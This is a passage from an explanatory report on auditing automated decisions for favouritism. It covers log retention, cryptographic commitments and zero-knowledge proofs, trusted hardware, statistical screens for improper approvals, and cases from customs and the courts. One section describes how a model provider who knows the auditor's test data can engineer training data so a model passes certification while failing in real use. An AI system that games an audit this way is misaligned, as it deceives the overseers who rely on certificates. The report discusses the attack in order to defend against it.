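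Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, give the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Providers that are financial institutions must keep the logs with their other records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

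Six months is short for detecting favouritism. Investigators took more than seven years to connect Wisconsin's rigged draw of December 2007 to Tipton.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has also postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The EU published the regulation on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit, hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

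### Rowicz and the secret judge generator

A Polish case raised the question of how much outsiders should be able to verify. Poland's courts assign cases to judges with SLPS, a random allocation system that the Minister for Justice developed. Random allocation is meant to stop anyone from steering a case to a friendly judge, but someone could still do so by secretly changing the generator. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* explains, the source code is secret, and neither the parties nor the judge can check how the system works.

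The Regional Court in Warsaw asked the EU Court of Justice whether a judge chosen this way counts as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. The Warsaw court said that an administrative body called the college had improperly released the original judge from her cases before SLPS drew a replacement. It also asked about the secret code and the lack of any way to assess how vulnerable it was to errors and manipulation.

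In a non-binding opinion to the Court in March 2026, Advocate General Spielmann objected mainly to the human decision before the draw. In his view, EU law forbids national rules that let a college take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons. He accepted random allocation as long as safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference.

The Court ruled on October 15, 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that the replacement counts as an independent and impartial tribunal when the original judge had asked to be released, even if the judge concerned cannot challenge the reassignment. The Warsaw court described the release differently. The Court also said that SLPS should have transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

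Transparent rules don't prove that a particular draw followed them. Lotteries publish their rules too, and Tipton's machines still broke them on a few evenings a year. The ministry could offer better evidence without publishing its code by lodging a hash of the approved program with an independent body, taking each random seed from a public source that nobody controls, and letting an auditor replay the draws. But replaying a draw wouldn't reveal the interference that the Warsaw court alleged, because the college acted before the draw began. The log would have to start with the original judge's assignment and record who took her cases away and why.

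## Proving that the same model was applied to everyone

Replay requires an auditor to see the approved model and the applicants' files, and a lender may want to keep both secret. Cryptography lets the lender prove that a decision came from a particular model without revealing the model or the application.

### Procedural regularity

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term procedural regularity for decisions made under an announced set of rules that the operator applies consistently in every case. They list four requirements:

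- The same rule produced every decision.
- The operator fixed and recorded the rule before it knew who would apply.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random numbers the rule uses.

The invented lender's twelve improper approvals break the first requirement, even though they barely change the approval rates of large groups. Conversely, a rule that treats one group badly is still procedurally regular if the lender applies it to everyone.

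Applicants cannot enforce procedural regularity by checking their own cases, so someone else has to check the approvals. Kroll and colleagues point out that applicants' own checks miss departures from the rule that benefit them.

The American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year, shows why publishing the rules isn't enough. Some applicants suspect that the State Department favours people who have helped the United States, which could expose winners to reprisals. The department can't publish the list of applicants, because many want their applications kept private. Publishing the program wouldn't prove the draw was fair either, because it uses new random numbers each time, so running it again would produce different winners. If the department published anonymous record numbers instead of names, an employee could still assign a winning number to a friend after the draw.

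### Commitments

A commitment lets the lender fix its choice of model without revealing the model. The lender combines its model file with a random number, called the opening key, and publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the two. If it later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. As with the hashes in a provenance log, this check would expose any later change to the model.

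The opening key keeps the model secret. Without it, an outsider who knew that the toy lender's model consisted of three small whole numbers could compute the fingerprint of every combination until one matched.

A commitment doesn't prove that the lender used the committed model. The lender could commit to a meaningless file, or refuse to open the commitment when a court asks. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could then assume whatever is least favourable to the lender, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the lender used the committed model without revealing the model itself.

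### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a classic example, two millionaires agree that the richer one will pay for lunch, and use such a proof to find out who that is without disclosing their wealth.

The toy lender refused Ana because weights of 2, 1 and 4 gave her a score of 3, below the threshold of 5. Suppose the lender commits to those weights but secretly uses 3, 2 and 3 for Ana, which raises her score to 5. To justify the approval, it would have to prove that the committed weights give her at least 5. They give her only 3, so the lender can't produce a valid proof.

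*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how modern systems do this. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form. The lender encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial and commits to it. The verifier then checks the polynomial's values at a few random points.

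Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the verifier picks from 2⁶⁴ possible points, a false calculation has at most about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of passing one check. The lender mixes in random values so that the verifier can learn nothing about the weights from the points it reveals.

### One loan decision, step by step

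A lender could combine these tools as follows:

1. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model, threshold and rules.
2. The applicant signs and submits an application, and the lender commits to its contents.
3. The lender makes the decision and returns a signed receipt, which contains the commitments to the model, the application and the decision.
4. The applicant's software sends a fingerprint of the receipt to an auditor.
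5. The lender produces a proof that the committed model, applied to the committed application, gives the committed decision.
6. The auditor checks the proof and confirms that the receipt contains the same model commitment as everyone else's.

Suppose the lender approves a favoured applicant who scored 560, although the threshold is 600. It can't produce a valid proof of that approval with the published commitment. It could commit to a second, more generous model and use that for the proof, but the auditor would then see a different commitment on that applicant's receipt.

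Kroll and colleagues propose a similar design for the visa lottery. The State Department would commit to its program well before the draw, and also to the applications it received. The random seed would come partly from outside the department. A proof would then show that the committed program, applications and seed produced the announced winners.

### Certificates of group fairness

Much of the research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning tries to prove that a model treats groups similarly, not that the same model was applied to everyone. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a fairness score from a model's weights and published population statistics, such as the average income of each group. It proved the score of a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a laptop. The method is fast because it never runs the model on anyone's application.

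The score is a very loose upper limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates. One simple model with an actual gap of 0.192 received a score of 10.32, although a gap can't exceed 1. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing similar models.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) designed a certificate for American bank supervisors that uses real applications. They ran a model on 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022 and proved the approval gap in 32 batches, taking under four seconds per batch. The certified gap was within 0.29 percentage points of the gap in the full test data. Twelve extra approvals in the lender's smaller group would change the lender's gap by 0.006 points, about a fiftieth of that 0.29-point difference.

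Both certificates can show that a bank didn't invent its fairness figures, but they inherit the blind spot of all group metrics.

### Certificates for individual decisions

The other kind of certificate proves that the committed model made a particular decision. Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system that lets a financial institution prove that its approved model produced a given credit score. Producing a proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds for a neural network with 7,800 parameters, trained on German credit data.

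The system was designed for audits on request, which works well if the auditor already suspects someone. An auditor with no suspects would want a proof for every decision. At 0.74 seconds each, a million proofs would take one computer about nine days.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) combines the two kinds of certificate. Every applicant gets a signed receipt, which adds about a quarter of a second, and the auditor gets a fingerprint of it. Later, the operator proves the approval gap across all its decisions. For a random sample of them, it also proves that the committed model produced each decision and that the application matches the receipt.

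From a million decisions, the audit samples 3,800 in a group of 200,000 and 3,800 in a group of 800,000. An operator that falsified enough decisions to change the gap between the groups by one percentage point would have about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. But the sample would have only a 21% chance of including any of the lender's twelve favoured applicants if they all belonged to the smaller group, and under 6% if they all belonged to the larger one.

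| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A group fairness score | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Uddin and colleagues | The approval gap among 32,768 applications | A mortgage model | 32 proofs of under 4 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | That the committed model made one decision | 7,800 parameters | 0.74 seconds |
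| | | 3.5 million parameters | About 8 seconds |
| Franzese and colleagues | The gap among a million decisions, and the model behind 7,600 of them | Logistic regression | About 5,000 seconds |
| | | 42.5 million parameters | About 112 days (estimated) |

Sampling saves a lot of time with large models. Franzese and colleagues estimate that proving a single decision by a model with 42.5 million parameters would take 535 seconds, so proving a million would take about 17 years on one laptop.

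Many credit models are far smaller, and a lender that uses one could check every decision. The audit of the logistic regression took less than 0.7 seconds per sampled decision. At that rate, checking all million decisions would take about a week on the same laptop and would find every approval that the committed model didn't produce. Proofs can be even faster in large batches. Zhang and colleagues proved all 45,222 of a logistic regression's decisions in 5.4 seconds, although they didn't have to match applications to receipts, which is the slowest part of the OATH audit.

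Other types of model are harder to prove results for. Uddin and colleagues found that EZKL, a widely used proving tool, needed custom work to handle gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. Language models are harder still. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a million loan recommendations would take 28 years.

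Rounding is another complication, because these proofs use whole numbers and must approximate the model's decimals. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, the approximation can introduce an error of up to 0.1%, which is 0.6 points either way at a threshold of 600. If the lender has 2,000 applicants per point near the threshold, the original and rounded models could produce different decisions for as many as 2,400 people. The lender can avoid this by using the rounded model for its real decisions too.

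### What a valid proof leaves open

Like replay, a proof can't reveal a favour that someone built into the model before the lender committed to it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds weight for a particular postcode, gender and birth month, a combination that could single out one person.

An operator can also prove some properties of the model, such as that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. A lender could prove that changing an applicant's name and account number would not change the decision. Like a swap test, this proof would miss a trigger unrelated to identity.

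**The inputs may be false.** Like replay, a proof doesn't show that the inputs are true. Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants report their data truthfully, and leave enforcement to the law. The lender could make false inputs harder to enter by requiring credit bureaus and employers to sign the data they supply. An officer then couldn't change an income figure without invalidating the signature, although a dishonest employer could still sign a false figure.

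**The decision may bypass the system.** Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that an operator could keep producing proofs about the committed model while running a different one in production. Receipts make this harder, but in OATH the applicant sends the fingerprint to the auditor, and the security analysis assumes that applicants and operators don't collude. That assumption is unrealistic for targeted favouritism. If a favoured applicant never sends the fingerprint, the auditor may not know that the decision exists.

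The bank that pays out the loans could close this gap by refusing to release money without a valid proof. The lender would then need a separate procedure for legitimate overrides, such as requiring a manager's signature and a proof that the model refused the applicant.

The operator can also add decisions that shouldn't exist. Kroll and colleagues note that someone running the visa lottery could enter invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the place to a friend. Proving that every entry belongs to a real applicant requires further techniques, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

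### Certified models that fail in use

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a certificate can be misleading even if all the cryptography works. They studied model providers that know the auditor's test data in advance, which can happen when auditors use public datasets or reuse old ones. Such a provider can design its training data so that the model does well on the test and badly elsewhere. One model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy, but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind.

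In this attack, the provider designs the training data, trains the model on it honestly, commits to the resulting model and truthfully proves how it performed on the test. A standard statistical comparison of the training and test data did not reveal the problem either.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to the attack. Some of the six did not specify where the test data should come from, but suggested using public datasets. OATH was among the three that resisted the attack, because it measures fairness on the decisions that real customers receive.

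The proposed remedy is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. The provider should commit to the model first, and the auditor should then draw fresh test cases and use them only once. This makes a certificate of accuracy or group fairness much more trustworthy, but fresh test cases would probably still miss favouritism towards twelve people.

### Proving how the model was made

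A proof of training extends the guarantee to the model's development. The developer commits to the dataset, the training procedure and the random seed, then proves that together they produce the committed model. This rules out edits to the weights after training and, if the seed comes from outside the company, tampering with the training randomness.

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one such system, ZkAudit, which can prove the training of an image classifier and a recommendation model without revealing the weights or the data. The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Franzese and colleagues chose not to prove every step of training because it would be "prohibitively costly". Suppose the lender trains a neural network by going through 600,000 past loans ten times. Training on a loan once takes roughly three times as much computation as deciding one, so the proof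 would have to cover about as much computation as 18 million loan decisions.

Like a build record, a proof of training doesn't stop the developer from engineering the data. The models that Luck and colleagues used to deceive auditors would pass, because only their training data were unusual. A model that a developer picked from thousands of honest training runs would also pass, unless the developer had registered the search in advance. If the auditor can see the data and code, retraining the model gives much the same assurance with far less computation.

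### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is a faster alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. This signed statement is called an attestation.

The lender could train its model in one enclave and make decisions in another. The auditor would check the attestations to confirm which program trained the model and which model was running when someone applied. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend using attestation alongside their proofs because it can show that the committed model is the one in production.

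Programs in an enclave run at close to normal speed, as Uddin and colleagues note, so a lender could use a model that would be too large or complicated for a zero-knowledge proof. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, its supply chain and its attestation service. Researchers have also broken into Intel's enclaves. The Foreshadow attack extracted secrets, and the Plundervolt attack corrupted calculations by lowering the processor's voltage. These attacks are a particular concern with targeted favouritism, because the culprit may administer the machine.

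Uddin and colleagues consider the choice between hardware and proofs a policy decision for supervisors. A lender could also use both, with an enclave for everyday decisions and a zero-knowledge proof for any decision that an auditor questions.

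## Searching past decisions for favoured parties

Fraud examiners start from the people who benefited, rather than from the model as replay and cryptographic proofs do. They look for decisions that the file doesn't justify, and for connections between the beneficiaries and someone who could have arranged the decision. They need records of decisions and people, but not the model. The Hot Lotto investigators worked this way when they searched past winners for Tipton's friends.

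### Decisions better than the file explains

A residual is the difference between the decision an applicant got and the decision that similar applicants usually get. An auditor can calculate residuals in four steps:

1. The auditor collects past decisions, along with the details that the lender may legitimately consider, such as income, debts and repayment history.
2. The auditor divides the applicants into ten groups and predicts each group's decisions with a statistical model fitted to the other nine. This way, nobody's own decision influences the prediction for them.
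3. The auditor subtracts each prediction from the actual decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.
4. The auditor ranks the results and examines the largest.

An applicant who got a loan despite a predicted 3% chance of approval has a residual of 0.97. The same method works for loan terms. If similar borrowers pay 11% interest and one pays 6%, the auditor can ask why. Favours often take the form of better terms. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues studied every commercial loan in Mexico from 2003 to 2012 and found that banks gave politically connected firms larger loans, lower interest margins, more time to repay and lower collateral requirements. If staff negotiate such terms by hand, replaying the model would not reveal the favour.

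Many large residuals have innocent causes, because a file doesn't contain everything. A manager may have seen a signed contract that will double a company's revenue, and forgotten to record it.

The screen also misses false inputs. If an officer overstated a cousin's income, the approval will look justified from the file, though the edit history might still help expose it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications where software calculated the rating from hard information, such as income. Loan officers whose incentives depended on volume entered some applications several times to get them over the cut-off. The study also found that loans were more likely to default the more attempts the officer had made. These officers wanted to make more loans, not to help particular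 people, so repeated attempts are evidence of manipulation but not of favouritism. An officer who makes repeated attempts for only three applicants in a year is more interesting to an auditor than one who does so every day.

### Links between beneficiaries and insiders

The auditor can also check whether beneficiaries are connected to anyone with the opportunity to help them. This requires a list of insiders, including contractors and the vendor's staff. The auditor puts names and addresses into a standard format, then looks for borrowers who share an address, phone number or bank account with an insider. For companies, the auditor also compares directors and owners.

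The rarer a shared detail is, the more strongly it suggests that two people are connected. Two people who use the same bank account almost certainly know each other, but two people who live in a building with 300 flats may never have met. Sharing a common surname such as Smith is also weak evidence of a connection.

Indirect links matter because a favoured party can own several companies. *Growth by Intervention* (2026) lists 29 politically connected Hungarian construction firms, about two-thirds of which trace back to four people. Someone who treated each firm as independent would miss most of that concentration. If the lender's twelve loans went to twelve companies with one owner, the auditor should likewise count them as twelve loans to one beneficiary.

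### Overrides concentrated on one employee or client

Suppose 20 managers at the lender make 8,000 overrides a year, or about 400 each. If one of them arranged all twelve favours, the extra overrides would be indistinguishable from normal variation, as they would be in a loan officer's approval rate.

Counting overrides by pairs of people is more revealing. Suppose 100 brokers bring in the applicants concerned, and each broker's applicants receive 80 overrides. If managers receive cases at random, each manager should handle about four overrides for each broker. If all twelve favoured parties came through one broker, the corrupt manager would have about 16 overrides for that broker. An honest pair has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of reaching 16. With 2,000 pairs of managers and brokers, the chance that any honest pair reaches 16 is about 1%. If the twelve came through twelve different brokers,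 no pair would stand out.

In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) used this idea in Madagascar, where official rules require import declarations to be assigned to inspectors at random. They looked for inspectors and brokers who worked together more often than expected (VoxDev, *Corruption in Customs*). The declarations that departed from random assignment carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to call them fraudulent and cleared them faster. The scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and a few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the losses. When a third party took over the assignment, the results confirmed that the method worked but also revealed a new form of manipulation.

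An unusual pair can have an innocent explanation if cases aren't assigned at random. One manager may speak Portuguese and handle everything from a broker with Brazilian clients. The auditor therefore has to calculate the expected number of overrides from the managers' actual rota and specialisms.

### What happens when the screens are combined

Each screen produces far more false alarms than real findings because improper approvals are rare. Suppose the residual screen flags 10 of the lender's 12 favoured parties and 0.5% of its roughly 600,000 proper approvals, or 3,000 cases. Only 10 of the 3,010 flagged cases would involve favoured parties, a precision of 0.3%.

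The auditor then runs the link test on those 3,010 cases. Suppose it keeps 8 of the 10 real cases and 6 (0.2%) of the 3,000 false alarms. That leaves 14 cases, of which 8 are real.

| Stage | Improper approvals | Proper approvals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approvals | 12 | 599,988 | 0.002% |
| After the residual screen | 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| After an independent link test | 8 | 6 | 57% |
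| After a correlated link test | 8 | 150 | 5% |

If each file takes half an hour to review, 3,010 files take about 1,500 hours and 14 take a working day. With random sampling, the auditor would have to check about 133,000 approvals for a 95% chance of finding at least one favoured party.

The improvement depends on the two signals being independent among honest cases, meaning that a proper approval with a large residual is no more likely than any other to involve a link to an insider. This assumption could easily be wrong. If the lender offers its own employees easier terms, their loans will have better terms than their files would predict, and the employees and their households will have links to staff. Suppose this raises the share of false alarms with a link from 0.2% to 5%. The link test then keeps 150 of the 3,000 false alarms, and only about one in 20 of the remaining cases is real.

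The lender can reduce the problem by comparing staff loans with other staff loans. It can also measure the correlation by checking how common links are among approvals with unremarkable residuals. If links become steadily more common as residuals rise, even in the middle of the range, some of the overlap among the highest residuals is probably not due to favouritism.

### Teacher cheating in Chicago

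Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, used two signals to look for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' standardised tests. Their data included every pupil's answer to every question for grades 3 to 7 in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000.

The first signal was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year. Pupils keep at least part of what a good teacher teaches them, but a gain from altered answers disappears. The second signal was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as identical blocks across many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In one suspected class, over half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's scores rose by 1.7 grade levels that year, compared with an average of 0.9, and then fell.

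Some honest classes show both signals by chance. If the signals are independent among honest classes, a minimum estimate of the number of cheating classes is

N(cheating) = N(both) − N × A × S

Here N(both) is the number of classes with both signals, N is the total number of classes, A is the share of honest classes with suspicious answers, and S is the share of honest classes with unusual scores. For the lender, the same formula gives 14 − 600,000 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 14 − 6 = 8 improper approvals.

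Jacob and Levitt estimated the natural relationship between the signals rather than assuming independence. They used a part of the data where they expected little cheating, such as classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles for suspicious answers. Over most of the range there was almost no relationship. Among classes with the most suspicious answers, unusual scores suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess, about 200 classes a year, or 4% to 5%, to cheating. The true figure was probably higher, because the method often missed moderate cheating when they simulated it by altering answers themselves.

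This estimate is much more certain than any accusation based on it. Jacob and Levitt note that they could not be completely certain that any individual class had cheated. With a stricter threshold, each accusation is more likely to be correct, but fewer cheats are caught.

In 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt test the method by retesting classes under tighter security a few weeks after the original exam. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports results from 117 classes. These included 72 that the screen had picked out, four that anonymous tips had named, and two control groups, one with large gains but normal answers and one that the school system chose at random.

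On the reading retest, classes with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points, more than the roughly 15 points a typical pupil gains in a year. Classes with only suspicious answers lost 8.8, and classes with large gains and normal answers improved slightly. The randomly chosen classes lost 2.3 points on reading and maths combined, so low effort on the retest could explain only a small part of the suspected classes' losses. The school system opened investigations into 29 classes. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade that had led to disciplinary action.

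The original screen averaged a class's rank on four measures of suspicious answers. In the retests, counting how many of the four measures put a class in the top 1% predicted its losses better. Classes in the top 1% on all four lost about 21 points more than classes below the 90th percentile on all four. A lender could tune its own screens in the same way, but only if it had a reasonable number of confirmed cases.

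### Loans to politically connected firms

*Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (Khwaja and Mian, 2005) used data on every corporate loan in Pakistan from 1996 to 2002, covering 93,316 firms. It counted a firm as connected if one of its directors had stood in the 1993 or 1997 elections. Connected firms borrowed 45% more than other firms and had 50% higher default rates.

A larger loan to a politically connected firm might reflect a greater need for money rather than a favour. Khwaja and Mian therefore looked at firms that borrowed from both government and private banks, and compared each firm's loans from the two, so that its size and general need for credit couldn't explain the difference. Government banks lent more than private banks to firms in general, and the gap was 29% larger for connected firms. Private banks showed no favouritism. Connected firms also got more credit from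 government banks after their politician won an election.

Social goals, such as creating jobs in a politician's district, do not seem to explain the government banks' favouritism. Banks with an explicit social purpose showed no political bias, and the favouritism was just as strong when the firm was in a different province from the politician's constituency.

About 23% of the firms were connected, so this was favouritism on a far larger scale than the lender's twelve cases. Comparing decisions across banks would still be useful for a single suspect. If a borrower's credit report shows that five other banks refused a loan on the same information, the auditor has reason to look at the approval more closely. Other banks may have stricter rules, so the auditor should make the same comparison for some ordinary borrowers.

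Khwaja and Mian identified connections by matching directors' first, middle and last names with those of candidates. Some matches must have been different people with the same name, and the method missed firms connected through a relative. Both errors made the average effect look smaller than it was. That is tolerable in a study of 93,316 firms, but in an investigation of one borrower, a false match means suspecting the wrong person.

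### Screening public contracts

Governments already run similar screens on public contracts. According to Open Contracting Partnership (2024), the Dominican Republic's procurement agency monitors every purchase in real time for 21 warning signs. This monitoring and other reforms led to bans on more than 60 suppliers in 2023.

Such warning signs, or red flags, include a single bidder or a very short deadline, but they don't always work well. In *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers*, Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas (2025) tested them on 2.3 million Mexican contracts from 2011 to 2022. About 1,700 of the suppliers had received official sanctions for corruption or fake invoices. Ranking the contracts by a standard red-flag score found only 0.63 times as many of the sanctioned suppliers' contracts as random guessing, averaged over the ranking. The best machine-learning model found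 2.3 times as many as guessing. The most useful information was a supplier's position in the network of buyers and suppliers. Contracts at the densely connected centre were more suspicious, although earlier research found that this pattern varies by country.

The model treated suppliers without a sanction as unknown rather than innocent, because many corrupt suppliers have never been caught. But the sanctions were a skewed sample. Three-quarters of the contracts were direct awards, which a buyer gives to a supplier without competition. These leave fewer documents for auditors to examine, so they lead to sanctions less often. A model trained on past sanctions therefore partly learns which kinds of corruption get caught, and can rate suppliers that get almost all their business from direct awards as safe. A lender that trained a model on its past fraud cases would have the same problem.

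A screen that worked on one fraud may also do worse on another. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports a method that recognised bid-rigging with 97% accuracy when trained and tested on a single cartel. Across different cartels and countries, accuracy was 70% to 84%.

For the lender, a model 2.3 times better than guessing would be a poor screen on its own. It would raise the share of improper approvals among the files an auditor opens from one in 50,000 to roughly one in 22,000.

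### Tests of whether courts assign cases at random

Courts are a good place to study overrides and favouritism because many publish their judgments and claim to assign judges by a neutral procedure. In *Automated assignment of judges to court panels*, Büchel, Kiener and colleagues (2022) examined Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, which has used assignment software since it opened in 2007. They linked the software's logs to 47,291 judgments from 2008 to 2018 and compared the judges in the logs with those named on the judgments.

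In 45% of cases, someone chose at least one judge by hand. In 39%, the panel changed after the first assignment. Almost half of these changes, affecting 17% of panels, happened in a separate case management system, so the assignment software recorded no reason for them. The software had 119 users over the period, including clerks and administrative staff.

Büchel and colleagues warn against hastily calling such interventions manipulation. Judges fall ill, and related cases often belong together. When users entered a reason, it usually described a problem that simple changes to the software could have solved. If someone had steered one case in 1,000, an auditor would have to find about 47 steered cases among more than 21,000 with a manual assignment. The court could make that search much easier by changing the software to handle the common reasons, so that fewer cases needed a manual assignment.

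When a court says assignment is random, an auditor can test the claim statistically. The simplest test is to count each judge's cases. If ten judges share 1,000 cases, each should get about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A judge with 130 cases is more than three standard deviations above the average, which deserves an explanation. But steering twelve cases to one judge would raise that judge's expected total only to about 111, which is well within normal variation.

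A count test also needs to allow for legitimate rules. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, studied 628,819 cases at Brazil's Supreme Court. One of its 11 seats received 13.4% of the cases, compared with an equal share of 9.1%. They estimated each seat's chance of getting a new case, adjusting for periods when a seat was vacant or its judge was the court's president. After a Bonferroni correction, they rejected equal chances for all 14 types of case under their first model, and for all but one under a second model that also considered how many cases each seat had received before.

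Most of the differences were small, though, and the court's own rules might explain them. A judge who already has a case also receives related ones, and the researchers had no data on which cases were related. They conclude that statistics calculated afterwards can't show whether any particular case was assigned fairly.

The Swiss software would fail a test of randomness even if nobody interfered with it, because it gives each case to the suitable judges with the lowest past workload and uses chance only to break rare ties. An auditor should replay that rule instead of testing for randomness.

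Another test is whether something that happened before the assignment predicts which judge gets the case. Hüther and Kleiner, in *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcies?*, applied it to American corporate bankruptcies from 2010 to 2020. Judges in these cases can order a company's liquidation, which tends to hurt unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets. Hedge funds that were unsecured creditors were significantly less likely than secured ones to get a judge with a record of ordering liquidation. This was also true in districts that said they assigned judges at random.

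The effect was strongest when the fund had invested shortly before the bankruptcy or had a seat on the company's board. Hüther and Kleiner interpret this as evidence that funds influence which judge is assigned. Earlier researchers had found that the bankrupt company's characteristics did not predict the judge. Testing the wrong party's characteristics can therefore miss favouritism. For the lender, testing whether applicants' age or region predicts which officer handles them would not detect favouritism towards an officer's friends.

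### Using later outcomes

Defaults can help confirm a suspicion, but they are a poor way to start a search. Suppose 5% of the lender's ordinary borrowers default, and half of the twelve favoured ones do. An auditor who examined every default would be looking for six improper loans among about 30,000.

Defaults are much more informative about the 14 cases that passed both screens. At those rates, a default would raise the chance that a flagged approval was improper from 57% to 93%, while full repayment would lower it only to 41%. The auditor should also check where the repayments came from, because a second improper loan could have paid off the first.

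The main drawback is delay. A five-year loan can take years to go bad, and by then the employee may have left and the lender may have deleted its logs. Jacob and Levitt faced this problem in 2002, when they had to choose classes for retesting before the next year's scores existed. Without those scores, they found it harder to tell cheating from real improvement.

An operator can run a new check instead of waiting for an outcome, as Chicago did with its retests. A food safety agency could send a different inspector, unannounced, to restaurants that had passed suspiciously often and to a random sample for comparison. Without such checks, a restaurant that escapes inspection would have no failed inspection on record.

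For some decisions, later outcomes may not reveal favouritism. A patient who gets a liver out of turn may recover well. The harm falls on whoever should have received it, and the favoured patient's medical record doesn't show that harm.

### Privacy and false accusations

Link tests are intrusive because the lender has to compare customers' addresses and bank accounts with those of its employees, and perhaps collect the names of employees' relatives, who never agreed to take part. If the residual screen comes first, the auditor needs to examine the connections of 3,010 borrowers instead of 600,000. But this order misses any favoured party whose file looks normal, such as an applicant with a false income, so an auditor who suspects false inputs may need the wider search. An outside examiner could also reduce the intrusion by holding both lists and telling the lender only about the matches.

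False alarms are also more likely for people with common names and for people in small towns, where half the customers may know someone at the local branch. A link to an employee is weak evidence of favouritism there, so the auditor should compare the town's borrowers with each other.

Even in the favourable calculation, six of the final 14 borrowers have done nothing wrong. Each is linked to an employee, who may also come under suspicion. The auditor can mix the 14 files with ordinary ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which, so that the flag doesn't influence their judgement. If the reviewers check original payslips and the reasons for any override before anyone contacts the borrower or freezes a loan, they can probably clear most of the six without an accusation.

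## Insider controls and what known cases show about them

Searching past decisions finds a favour only after someone has arranged it. Insider controls restrict who can change a decision system and ensure a colleague sees each change, so one person can't easily arrange a favour alone. Incidents at a port, a hospital and an AI company show what people with legitimate access can do when such controls are missing or bypassed.

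### Rotterdam: containers that skipped inspection

Gerrit G. worked in the Rotterdam customs department that selects containers for screening before they arrive. DutchNews.nl's *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role* reports that he took his clients' containers out of the system in return for 7.5% of the value of the drugs inside. NL Times' *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port* reports that a middleman approached him and introduced him to the people who paid him. A court found him guilty over two transports, in November 2014 and April 2015, carrying a total of 3,400 kg of cocaine, and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

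Gerrit G.'s department selected containers for inspection, so he didn't need to break into anything. By the time police intercepted a 400 kg shipment and arrested him, he had earned at least €3.5 million. Colleagues might have noticed that he flew business class to Curaçao several times a year, but requiring a second officer to approve every removal from the inspection list could have stopped the first container.

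In a later case, prosecutors accused another customs officer, Hassan O., of marking a container as having passed its controls before the ship had reached Rotterdam. The container held 1,516 kg of cocaine, hidden among mangoes. In closing arguments, the prosecution asked for a 12-year sentence and the defence for an acquittal, according to NL Times' *Customs agent linked to 1,500 kg cocaine bust could get 12 years*. The verdict was due in August 2020.

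The timing of the alleged entry should have been a warning. A simple program could hold any "already checked" entry for review if the ship has not yet arrived, without anyone having to suspect a particular officer. Prosecutors also linked O.'s username to a similar premature entry, for a container of bananas, in December 2018. His lawyers replied that colleagues could have used his login, and that a camera at the computers would have shown he was not involved. If staff can use each other's accounts, even a perfect log may not show who arranged a favour, because a username identifies only the account.

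### Houston: transplant acceptance criteria

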